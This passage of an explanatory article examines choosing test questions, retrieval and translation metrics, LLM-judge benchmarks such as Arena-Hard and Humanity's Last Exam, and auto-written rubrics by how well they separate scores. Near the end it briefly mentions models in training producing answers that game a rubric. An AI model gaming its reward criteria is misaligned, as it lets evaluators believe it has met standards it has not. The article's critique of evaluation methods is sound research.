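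Popham also argued that choosing questions for how well they spread scores favours those that depend on a child's home or inborn ability. One of his examples, slightly altered from a real test, told 12-year-olds that fruit always contains seeds and asked which of four foods was not a fruit. The answer was celery, which put children whose parents never bought it at a disadvantage. Since family income varies widely, Popham reasoned that such questions spread scores efficiently. However, a question can favour richer children even when nearly everyone gets it right, so his argument does not support the stronger claim in a later article from Edutopia, an education website, that about half the pupils will usually get a question right if success on it depends on social status.

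### What supports Popham's argument, and how test makers answer it

Some test makers remove questions because the answers lack spread. *Personality and unachieved treatment goals related to poor adherence to asthma medication* describes the design of a questionnaire on whether patients take their medicine. The researchers considered removing any statement with which no more than 20%, or at least 80%, of 157 respondents agreed or disagreed. They removed 29 statements for poor spread and analysed the remaining 17. Their rule took no account of how much a statement mattered to treatment.

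There is less support for the further claim that the dropped questions tend to be the important ones. Popham did not count the questions that test makers had dropped or ask anyone to rate their importance. He cited a 1983 study by Freeman and colleagues at Michigan State University, who compared five mathematics tests with four textbooks and found that the textbooks neglected between 50% and 80% of what the tests measured. Popham attributed this mismatch to the variety of American curricula, so it isn't evidence about the effect of choosing questions that spread out pupils' scores. Easy questions also aren't necessarily important, since pupils may all get a question right because it is trivial.

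Popham's case is stronger as a warning about how people use the results. He thought the tests did "a wonderful job" of comparing pupils with one another, but objected to judging schools by them. An article in the education magazine Kappan calls the evidence that scores reveal the quality of teaching "essentially nonexistent". That doesn't prove the tests fail to measure teaching quality, but it leaves schools with little reason to trust them to do so.

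Test makers' main safeguard is a content blueprint, or table of specifications. Before anyone looks at the statistics, the blueprint sets which topics and skills the test must cover and how many questions each one gets. Course notes from the University of Delaware tell future teachers to keep any sound question that the blueprint needs, even if it discriminates poorly, because discarding it lowers the test's validity. The notes also warn against treating high discrimination as proof of validity, since a question can correlate strongly with the total score even if the total doesn't measure what the test is meant to measure.

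Another reason to protect questions in this way is that, as the Delaware notes explain, a question about a minor part of the test can hardly correlate strongly with a total that comes mostly from the major part. Suppose 16 questions test recall and 4 test understanding, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two questions of the same kind and 0.1 between questions of different kinds. Each recall question then has a correlation of 0.50 with the rest of the test, and each understanding question only 0.25, although both kinds are equally consistent among themselves. A test maker who kept only the questions with the highest correlations would end up with a test of recall alone.

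A blueprint prevents this, but its categories are usually broad. If it requires three questions on drug doses and nearly all trainees know the dangerous ones, a test maker who still wants scores to spread out can meet the requirement with questions about rare drugs. The test then covers drug doses but leaves out the ones trainees most need to know. Preventing that requires judging each question individually. *Development of a questionnaire (EORTC module) to measure quality of life* describes such a judgment in a questionnaire for patients with bile duct and gallbladder cancer. The developers kept a question about difficulties with drainage tubes and bags despite its low average score, because clinicians considered it important for the few patients who have them.

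### When high discrimination is a warning

In 1987 John de Jong, who made foreign-language listening tests for the Dutch National Institute for Educational Measurement, showed the psychometrician Geoff Masters two odd questions. Masters (1993) describes this in *Undesirable Item Discrimination*. De Jong based each question on a recording of native speech, such as an extract from German radio, and gave the tests to both Dutch students and native speakers of the same age.

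One question discriminated much less than the others. De Jong listened again and found that the speaker had contradicted himself, so even native speakers had trouble telling what he meant. A second question, in a German test, discriminated unusually well. Native speakers did far better on it than Dutch students, but the recording was a conversation about German politics, so young Germans could draw on their knowledge of the subject as well as the language. De Jong deleted both questions.

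The case for deleting the second question depends on his reading of it. He didn't test, for example, whether Dutch students who followed German politics found it easier. One could also argue that the question belonged in the test because understanding a country's radio requires some knowledge of its politics. Messick expected this kind of disagreement about what counts as irrelevant.

Masters concluded in *Item discrimination* (1988) that a question can discriminate strongly because it depends on a second, unwanted trait that tends to accompany the one the test maker wants to measure. Abler people then have an advantage on that question beyond their ability. The question's correlation with the total score does not expose the problem, because the second trait raises that correlation.

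He named three possible sources. The first is opportunity to learn, which differs when stronger pupils are in classes that have covered the topic. The second is opportunity to answer, which differs when slower pupils run out of time before they reach the question. The third is test-wiseness, or skill at taking tests, such as spotting the right option from its wording. Popham's celery question would fit the same pattern if children from richer homes also do better on the rest of the test.

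The journal that printed Masters's note added some other typical causes. One is a hard mathematics problem written in hard language, such as a question about the distance between two planets "at their syzygy". Another is a question that summarizes the others, like the "Overall, ..." item at the end of many surveys, which correlates well with the total because it repeats what the other items measure together.

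Masters recommended investigating questions with unusually high discrimination values as well as those with unusually low ones. The statistic identifies which questions to review, but a person has to work out why their values are unusual.

### The feedback loop

Masters also warned that the damage grows if test makers weight questions by their discrimination. The two-parameter model does this automatically when it estimates a person's ability, because it counts each right answer in proportion to the question's slope. The German politics question would therefore have counted for more than a sound question about the language.

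Linacre explains that estimating abilities and slopes from the same answers can also create a loop. A correct answer to a question with a steep slope raises a person's estimated ability, and a wrong answer lowers it. This widens the gap in estimated ability between people who answered correctly and those who didn't, so the question looks even more discriminating and its estimated slope rises. The cycle then repeats, and without a constraint the slope would grow indefinitely.

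A simplified version of the loop starts with equal weights, replaces each weight with the covariance between that criterion and the weighted total, and repeats. This procedure, called power iteration, normally converges on the leading eigenvector, the set of weights that gives scores the greatest spread. In the earlier example of 20 medical answers, where headings varied most and only one answer had the wrong dose, the dose has about 4% as much weight as headings after one round and a negative weight after the second. A procedure that rewards agreement with the total can therefore end up maximizing spread if it also uses the results to redefine the total.

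Software for the two-parameter model usually prevents a runaway loop by limiting the slopes and assuming a distribution of abilities in advance. The Rasch model avoids the loop because it holds all slopes equal while it estimates ability. Linacre's software calculates each question's slope only afterwards, as a description. Both approaches stop the estimation from amplifying an unwanted trait, but neither removes that trait from the test.

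### The attenuation paradox

A test can discriminate too sharply between people even when it measures only one trait. Making a test more reliable can make it less valid, which the psychologist Jane Loevinger called the "attenuation paradox" in 1954. People ordinarily expect the opposite, because random error attenuates, or weakens, a score's correlation with anything else.

Suppose ability is normally distributed and a test has 20 questions, each of which half the people get right. The table shows what happens as every question becomes a better indicator of ability:

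| Biserial correlation of each question with ability | Standard deviation of scores | Reliability | Correlation of total score with ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In the last row, everyone above average gets all 20 questions right and everyone below average gets none. The spread is as large as it can be and the reliability is perfect, but the 20 questions give no more information than one would. They can't distinguish someone slightly above average from the best person in the group.

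Varying the difficulty solves this, because different questions then separate people at different levels. Choosing questions by *D* or the point-biserial tends to narrow the range of difficulty, because both measures favour middling questions. Still, an ordinary test is more like the first two rows than the last two, and in those first two rows better discrimination improves both reliability and validity.

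Linacre takes a milder view of very high discrimination in *Item discrimination or slope estimation*, a help page for his Winsteps software. He writes that it makes the measurements look more precise than they are but doesn't make them worse, while noisy questions with very low discrimination do degrade them. But he adds that very high values usually mean something is wrong with a question.

### The defence of discrimination parameters

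Users of the Rasch model sometimes delete questions whose discrimination differs too much from the average. Hambleton, who defended models with more parameters, argued that deleting them can do more harm than estimating each question's discrimination. He and a colleague analysed more than 250 mathematics questions from a 1977 national assessment in the United States. The Rasch model poorly fitted questions with unusually low or high discrimination, and the two-parameter model fitted them considerably better. Test makers who insisted on the Rasch model would have had to discard some of the best questions or use a model that did not describe their data.

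Deleting questions can also change what a test measures. In Hambleton's example, a 75-question reading test from Maryland, the questions on identifying the main idea of a text fitted the Rasch model less well than those in the other four content areas. Removing them so that every question discriminated equally would have left a reading test with little about main ideas. Popham also feared that important content would disappear, but because test makers wanted questions that discriminate.

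Hambleton accepted Masters's point that some questions discriminate for bad reasons. He proposed looking for bias directly by checking whether people from different groups with the same overall ability do equally well on a question. This check could have exposed the German politics question, since de Jong had both native speakers and Dutch students. It helps less when nobody has thought of the relevant grouping, or when the unwanted trait varies within every group. Hambleton also insisted that a valid test takes careful judgment as well as item statistics.

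The defence has a practical limit because slopes are harder to estimate than difficulties. Hambleton cites work by the psychometrician Frederic Lord showing that with fewer than 200 test takers, equal weights do better than poorly estimated slopes. With larger samples, equal weights can waste a lot of information if the slopes really differ.

### Choosing by importance instead

None of this shows how different a test would be if its makers had chosen the questions by importance. Health care researchers have made that comparison, because patients can say which problems matter to them. Juniper, Guyatt and colleagues (1997), in *Clinical impact versus factor analysis for quality of life questionnaire construction*, used data from 150 adults with asthma of widely varying severity to choose questions in two ways. One, the impact method, chose the problems that patients most often regarded as important.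 The other, factor analysis, looked for a few underlying factors that explain the correlations between questions and kept the questions most closely tied to them.

The impact method produced a questionnaire of 32 questions and factor analysis one of 36, according to Jokovic, Locker and Guyatt (2006) in *Short forms of the Child Perceptions Questionnaire for 11–14-year-old children*. The two shared 20 questions. Factor analysis left out 12 questions that the impact method had chosen, including several about things that were important to patients. Juniper and colleagues did not compare how well the two questionnaires worked.

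Their experiment is only indirect evidence about selection for spread, because factor analysis selects on correlation. It drops questions that everyone answers the same way, since these cannot correlate with anything, but it also drops questions whose answers vary widely but don't correlate with the others. Fayers and Hand (1997), in *Factor-analysis, causal indicators and quality-of-life*, warn that the assumptions behind factor analysis may not suit questionnaires of this kind. For example, breathlessness and a medicine's side effects can both make life worse without tending to occur in the same people.

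Later comparisons used methods closer to those of test makers. Jokovic and colleagues shortened a questionnaire for children with dental problems, once by importance and once by stepwise regression, which picks the questions that best predict the total score. They report that Locker and colleagues had done the same with a questionnaire for older adults. *Clinimetric and psychometric strategies for development of a health measurement scale* (Marx, Bombardier and colleagues, 1999) compared two ways of choosing questions about arm disability, one using patients' ratings of importance and severity and the other based on item-total correlations. The last column of the table below shows how many questions two random selections would share on average.

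| Comparison | Questions available | Chosen by each method | In common | In common by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locker and colleagues | 49 | 14 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Jokovic and colleagues, longer version | 37 | 16 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Jokovic and colleagues, shorter version | 37 | 8 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Marx and colleagues | 70 | 30 | 16 | 12.9 |

In three of the four comparisons, knowing which questions predicted the total gave little or no indication of which ones mattered to patients. The exception is the longer children's version, in which both methods had to choose four questions from each of four areas of life. (Marx and colleagues counted the overlap after clinicians had edited both versions.)

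Yet the choice of questions often made little difference to how patients compared with one another. In the study by Marx and colleagues, agreement between patients' scores on the two versions was 0.93 before the clinicians' edits and 0.97 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores on Jokovic and colleagues' short versions correlated with scores on the full questionnaire at 0.87 to 0.98, with the versions chosen by regression correlating slightly more strongly. This is strong evidence that selecting by correlation need not ruin a measure. When most of the available questions are relevant and answers to them tend to correlate, different selections can rank people almost identically.

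Choosing questions by importance did not consistently reduce separation. Jokovic and colleagues tested how clearly shortened versions of a questionnaire distinguished children with tooth decay, misaligned teeth and clefts of the lip or palate. The longer version was 16% more precise than the full questionnaire when they chose questions by importance, but 15% less precise when they used regression. The shorter version was 8% more precise than the full questionnaire with importance and 18% more precise with regression. The study included only 123 children, so these differences are uncertain.

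Two versions that agree closely in one group of patients may still differ in how well they detect change. If a treatment relieves a problem that only one version asks about, only that version can measure the improvement directly. Locker and colleagues found that their regression version was better at telling groups of people apart, but many people had the lowest possible score on it, and the version based on importance was more sensitive to change.

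The impact method is also flawed, because it gives rare problems low scores even when they are devastating. Jokovic and colleagues calculated a problem's impact by multiplying how common it was by how much it bothered the children who had it. Applied strictly, the formula could have removed the question about drainage tubes that the cancer clinicians decided to keep.

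## Choosing metrics and benchmarks because they separate systems

Researchers who compare search engines or AI models choose metrics and whole benchmarks as well as single questions, and they often favour those that separate the most systems. The practice is most formal in research on search engines. A search metric scores the list of documents a system returns for a query, for example by the share of the first ten that are relevant. Several metrics can look equally reasonable, and asking users which one matches their experience is expensive. Sakai (2006), in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap*, proposed a cheaper comparison called discriminative power, the share of pairs of systems that a metric separates at a chosen level of statistical significance.

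### Discriminative power

To calculate it, a researcher takes two systems and finds the difference between their scores on each query. The question is how often chance would produce an average difference this large if the systems were equally good. Sakai's bootstrap method answers it by simulation. It shifts the differences so that their average is zero, draws many new sets of queries from them at random, and counts how often a new set gives a result at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value. If it is below a threshold such as 0.05, the metric separates the pair. The researcher then repeats this for every pair:

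discriminative power = pairs separated / all pairs

*Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) uses the same ratio with a simpler test, and warns that some of the separated pairs may not differ, because the threshold is not adjusted for the number of tests. With 64 systems there are 2,016 pairs, and a threshold of 0.05 would separate about 100 of them even if all the systems were equally good.

Researchers still use discriminative power to assess metrics. *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics* (2023) states that practitioners prefer metrics that separate more pairs, and *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) assesses a new metric partly by how many queries it needs to detect a difference. This preference is reasonable because somebody usually has to judge which documents are relevant to each query, so a metric that needs fewer queries saves work. Discriminative power is also a better guide than raw spread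 because it counts only differences that persist from query to query. A metric that assigned random scores would have a large spread but would separate only about 5% of pairs.

### A consistent but arbitrary ordering

However, a difference between systems can persist across queries without being relevant to their quality. Suppose someone scores ten search engines by the alphabetical position of their names. The difference between any two engines is the same on every query, so it cannot be attributed to chance variation between queries. The rule therefore separates all 45 pairs, which gives it perfect discriminative power.

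One could object that this rule isn't a metric at all, because it ignores what the engines return. But a rule that looks only at the results can do almost as well. In a common test, the size of a difference relative to chance is:

*t* = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of queries)

Suppose that, over 50 queries, two engines differ by an average of 0.02 in the share of relevant documents, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then *t* is 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.16, so relevance does not separate them. If the documents they return also differ by an average of 5 words in length, with a standard deviation of 10, *t* is 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.001. A researcher who compared the two metrics only by discriminative power would therefore choose word count.

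Changing what a metric rewards can raise its discriminative power. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023) adds a reward for rareness to standard metrics, so a system gains more from relevant documents that other systems miss. On one collection with 2,016 pairs of systems, a metric based on the first 100 results separated 61 pairs without the reward and 237 with the largest reward. On another collection, with 406 pairs, the number fell slightly, from 218 to 213. Rareness may be worth rewarding in a research competition, where new approaches are valuable, but a user who wants an answer has no reason to care whether other engines would also have found it. Counting separated pairs cannot determine which of these purposes a metric should serve. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022), whose method separates many more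 pairs than standard metrics do, acknowledges that discriminative power alone does not show that a method is effective.

### Statistical significance and practical size

Even when a metric measures something relevant, a significant difference can be too small to matter. The *t* statistic compares a difference with what chance would produce, and it grows with the number of queries even if the difference stays the same. Suppose one chatbot answers 80.0% of questions correctly and another 80.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the difference on a single question. On 1,000 questions *t* is 0.2, which is far from significant. On 100,000 questions it is 2.1, which is significant at the usual threshold, although the difference is still one question in 500.

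Discarding a metric that matters because it does not separate the systems is a more dangerous mistake than keeping a trivial one that does. If one chatbot recommends a fatal dose in 3 of 200 answers and another in none of 200, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so a count of fatal doses does not separate them. A hospital would still want to investigate those three answers before using the first chatbot.

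A researcher can guard against the first mistake by establishing beforehand how large a difference would change a decision. Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, shows how to estimate the overall difference required on a metric to reach a given level of confidence. If that difference is smaller than the one that would change the decision, the metric is already sensitive enough, and a more sensitive one would mostly add distinctions nobody needs.

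### Metrics that almost never tie

A metric that gives decimal scores ranks one output above the other in nearly every pair. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared automatic metrics for machine translation with expert translators, who had marked the errors in each translation. When two systems translated the same sentence, the experts gave them equal scores 42% to 53% of the time, depending on the languages, and in most of these cases neither translation had any errors. Two leading metrics with decimal scores, Metric-X and COMET-22, gave equal scores to only 0.1% to 1.3% of pairs.

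This does no harm if users ignore tiny differences. But for years the Workshop on Machine Translation, which runs an annual competition between metrics, used a statistic that penalized ties. Its formula from 2010 to 2012 and again from 2017 to 2020 was a variant of a rank correlation called Kendall's tau:

τ = (*C* − *D* − *T*) / (*C* + *D* + *T*)

*C* is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as the experts, *D* the number it puts in the opposite order, and *T* the number that it ties but the experts do not. Pairs that the experts tie are left out, so a metric loses nothing by separating them. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations, which make 15 pairs:

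| | Scores for the six translations | Pairs judged correctly, including ties | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| First metric | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 | 0.78 |
| Second metric | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 1.00 |

The second metric invents an order among four translations that the experts consider equal, and gets a perfect score.

The same formula for choosing evaluators rewarded them for making up differences. In data from the 2022 competition, MaTESe, a metric that often ties because it counts errors, scored −0.459. When Deutsch and colleagues broke its ties at random, its score rose to about 0.15, even though the random choices contained no information about the translations.

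Other formulas can reward too many ties. The 2022 competition used a version of tau that is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and the organizers left such sentences out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by tying on difficult sentences. MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270 on English-to-German translation, but its average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

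Deutsch and colleagues proposed scoring a metric by the share of all pairs it gets right, with a correct tie counting as much as a correct order. To be fair to metrics with decimal scores, they also treat two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give each metric its best result. By this measure, MaTESe came fourth of 18 in English to German. The results were close. The best metric, Metric-X, was right on 60.5% of pairs, and a dummy metric that called every pair a tie was right on 53.4%.

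A threshold chosen on 2021 data worked almost as well on 2022 data for English to German, but not for Chinese to English, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. So the threshold partly reflects how many ties a data set contains, and does not permanently settle how large a difference in quality is worth noticing.

*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of scoring the work of AI agents, still treats a high tie rate as a sign that a metric has limited resolution. That is true if the agents' work differed in quality, but if they did equally well, a tie is the correct result. Telling the two cases apart requires an independent judgment of their work.

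### Separability in benchmarks for language models

Benchmark makers adopted a similar goal when leading language models began to score about the same. An influential early example is Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries that Li, Chiang and colleagues released in 2024. The queries come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. One design goal was separability, the share of pairs of models whose confidence intervals do not overlap. The team also reported a strong correlation with human rankings.

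In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined what lay behind such clear rankings. They gave four judges a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judges compared two answers on each criterion and then overall, using a five-point scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The researchers told them not to mix the criteria and to choose a tie when in doubt.

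The first measure, schematic adherence, is how well the verdicts on the criteria predict the overall verdict. The researchers fitted this equation to each judge's verdicts:

overall verdict = constant + sum of (weight × verdict on each criterion) + error

They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the verdicts, and kept whichever explained more of the variance. The rest was unexplained:

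| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts that the criteria do not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges often fail to follow their own rubrics. But not all of the unexplained variance is noise. The instructions also asked the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the particular task, so a judge that put correctness first in a mathematics problem and style first in a poem would be following them, even though a single set of weights would predict its verdicts badly. Technical failures may account for some of the rest. The researchers could not extract DeepSeek's verdicts in 8% to 40% of cases, depending on the set-up, and recorded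 these as showing no preference. They almost never had this problem with GPT-4o-mini.

The second measure, psychometric validity, concerns whether the criteria are distinct. It is the average of three quantities:

- Cronbach's alpha, which is high if scores on one criterion are consistent across questions
- a cross-loading score, which is high if each criterion is tied mainly to its own underlying factor and not to those of other criteria
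- one minus the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within the same criterion

The criteria were barely distinct. In the first set of models, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Some of that correlation may be real, since the set ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that is presumably worse at everything. Still, completeness and conciseness should sometimes conflict. Having judges score one criterion at a time changed the scores a great deal but mostly preserved the ranking of models, so the overlap was not simply a result of asking for all the scores at once.

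Arena-Hard then turns the verdicts into a ranking. It counts a strong preference three times as much as a weak one and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single score for strength, like a chess player's Elo rating. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall results, even with the simpler equation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. For instance, a single score cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or show that two systems are better at different things.

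Aggregation also legitimately averages out noise. If only 10% of the variance in individual verdicts reflects stable differences between models and the rest is independent noise, averaging each model's score over 500 questions raises the stable share to about 98% of the variance in scores. Very noisy verdicts can therefore produce a precise ranking. But if the stable 10% comes from a preference for headings, the benchmark will precisely rank the models by their use of headings.

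The study covers one benchmark, one rubric and judges that are now old, and it doesn't compare Arena-Hard with a benchmark whose makers ignored separability. It therefore shows that a benchmark can separate systems clearly while its criteria explain little, but not whether pursuing separation was the cause. Later work with ten reasoning models is more favourable to LLM judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that changing the prompt or the judge rarely affected accuracy at classifying answers as right or wrong, although switching models could change how lenient the judge was by up to 56.1 percentage points. The paper concludes that LLM judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

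A ranking is less reliable when the models' scores are close. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed when a judge repeated them with random sampling switched on, or about 14 in a benchmark of 100 questions. It warns that this can reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart. But changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If changes are independent and equally likely in each direction, a second run would reverse a 10-point gap about 3% of the time and a 5-point gap about 17% of the time.

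*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that many published improvements are too small to detect with benchmarks in which an LLM judge scores answers one at a time against a rubric. On a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest difference these benchmarks could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median reported improvement was 0.28. All 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were smaller than that benchmark could reliably detect. When only ten leading models were compared, stable differences between them accounted for just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets. The paper attributes the limit to the scoring method, not to LLM judges as such, which were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

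### Questions kept because models fail them

Another way to spread out models' scores is to keep only the questions they get wrong. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that contributors competed for prizes and that the system rejected any question leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and Scale AI says 3,000 of those were selected for the first public release. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly caused the first models' low scores.

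Selecting questions by difficulty differs from selecting them by spread, because a question that every model fails doesn't separate any of them until a better model comes along. But it has a similar weakness. A model "fails" a question when its answer differs from the official one, even if the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the attempts had wrong official answers and no model ever matched one. All of these would pass the filter, but less than a fifth of all attempts did, so the wrong ones would make up about 27% of those that reached human review.

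Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were poorly placed to remove wrong answers, because they did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

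FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail, which it thought had encouraged trick questions. One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, it may not be a gas, and surveys of the Earth's composition don't include it. FutureHouse also objected that the question was trivia, when the exam was supposed to contain research-level problems. But the audit covered only questions that had passed the filter, so we can't tell from it how many of the errors the filter added.

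The exam's makers responded with their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. They said that experts often disagree about hard questions, especially in medicine. For the health-focused questions, the rate rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count against a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from how errors were counted. Even 18% is large compared with the differences between leading models on many benchmarks.

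After the first release, the makers also invited the public to report faulty questions. The final version had 2,500 questions when *Nature* published it in January 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*.

### Separation relative to noise

Selecting for separation can improve decisions if researchers also take noise into account. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied a practical problem in the development of language models. Developers often train small models on several sets of data and use the best set for a large model, which works only if the small models rank the data in the same order as large ones would. The researchers call the share of pairs in the same order decision accuracy. For each benchmark they calculated:

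signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's scores near the end of training / its average score

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while signal and noise each correlated little with it on their own. A wide spread of scores was useful only when it was large compared with the random changes in a model's score from one point in training to the next.

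Heineman and colleagues then used the ratio to improve benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 57 subjects. Keeping only the 16 with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6%, even though far fewer questions remained. They also replaced right-or-wrong marking with a measure based on the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. On a set of programming problems called MBPP, this raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68.3% to 95.3%. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, but on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it fell from 73.3% to 72.7% even though the ratio doubled.

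These gains help a developer who has already chosen what to measure. But decision accuracy compares small and large models on the same benchmark, so it rewards consistency, as discriminative power does. If some training data led models of every size to use more headings, a benchmark that counted headings could have a high ratio and excellent decision accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the ratio also reflects question quality. Earlier researchers identified 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and 10 of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so the overlap is suggestive but modest.

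## Training models to write criteria that separate answers

Each open-ended request usually needs its own rubric, because the criteria for an answer about chest pain don't apply to a poem. People can write good rubrics, but only slowly. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used a training set with about 49,000 human-written criteria for fewer than 3,400 prompts. Developers who need far more criteria now have language models write them. *RubricHub* (2026), for example, contains about 110,000 questions with automatically generated rubrics, which average more than 30 criteria each in writing and medicine.

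A model that sees only the question tends to write criteria that don't help. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on choosing the better of two answers in JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with a rubric it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% with a rubric it had written after seeing sample answers. A score below 50% on a choice between two answers suggests that ties counted as mistakes. If so, part of the improvement may come from criteria that merely break ties, because even a random guess in place of a tie would be right half the time.

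### Criteria drawn from contrasts

Many researchers therefore show the rubric writer a better and a worse answer and have it explain the difference. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for "hard rules", which restate the question's explicit requirements, and "principles", which describe what made the better answer good. The model then judged the two answers using the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the original preference. They used these rubrics to train one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. Together, the two models picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average across a range of tests, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training and 61.7% for the best rival of similar size.

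The filter tests agreement with a preference, which is safer than testing spread alone, but trivial criteria can still pass it. The filter checks the rubric as a whole, so a criterion about headings passes if the other criteria produce the right verdict. With only one pair of answers per question, a rubric that produced random verdicts would also pass half the time. The preferences may also be unreliable. For science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues used existing scoring models to rank the answers, so any bias those models have towards length or formatting can end up in the criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a similar filter.

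Researchers disagree about whether a rubric should include a requirement that both answers meet. *SibylSense* (2026) includes a comparison method that instructs the rubric writer to "maximize discriminativeness" and avoid criteria that both answers satisfy. If both answers advised emergency care for chest pain, a model following these instructions would leave emergency care out of the rubric. *QUBRIC* (2026) instead treats content that both answers share as probably essential and makes it a critical criterion. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) calls only for criteria that separate the answers, but requires each one to be labeled critical, major or minor.

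Criteria written from contrasts can also reflect quirks of the examples. In *GenRubric*, Chen and colleagues warn that criteria learned from preferences may separate the available answers without representing what the question requires. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, add that such criteria can absorb the preferences of the annotators or models that ranked the answers. Their system writes criteria from the differences between two answers without showing the rubric writer which one people preferred. A fixed guideline sets what to prioritize, and the judge can give a 0 on any criterion where the answers are equal. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) lists discouraging unnecessary criteria as one of two key challenges in comparing rubrics.

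*RubricHub* treats separation as a sign of quality and reports that its rubrics clearly separate the scores of models of different sizes. Larger models usually write better answers, so this is some evidence that the scores reflect answer quality. But larger models may also write longer answers, and a longer answer has more chances to meet 30 criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues generate new criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a prompt. One answer in each pair comes from the model being trained and the other from an earlier version of it. The comparing model lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, turns them into about eight new criteria and gives each a weight. Its instructions are to focus on what separates helpful answers from those that game the rubric, and to return an empty list if no meaningful criterion is missing.

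In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, two answers explain how to test for carbon dioxide, and both earn full marks for saying that limewater turns milky. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the chalky product is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which the researchers consider accurate but unnecessary. A criterion against that remark would matter little on most views. Yet in GRPO, the training method they used, it could determine the whole training signal for a group of otherwise equal answers.

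Their results suggest that the added criteria were useful overall. Models trained with these criteria scored higher than models trained with human criteria alone, even on fixed, human-written rubrics that contained none of the new criteria. Across all their tests, the improvement was up to 8%. They also prove that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. But the proof assumes quality is a fixed set of true criteria, so it gives no reason to add a criterion from outside that set.

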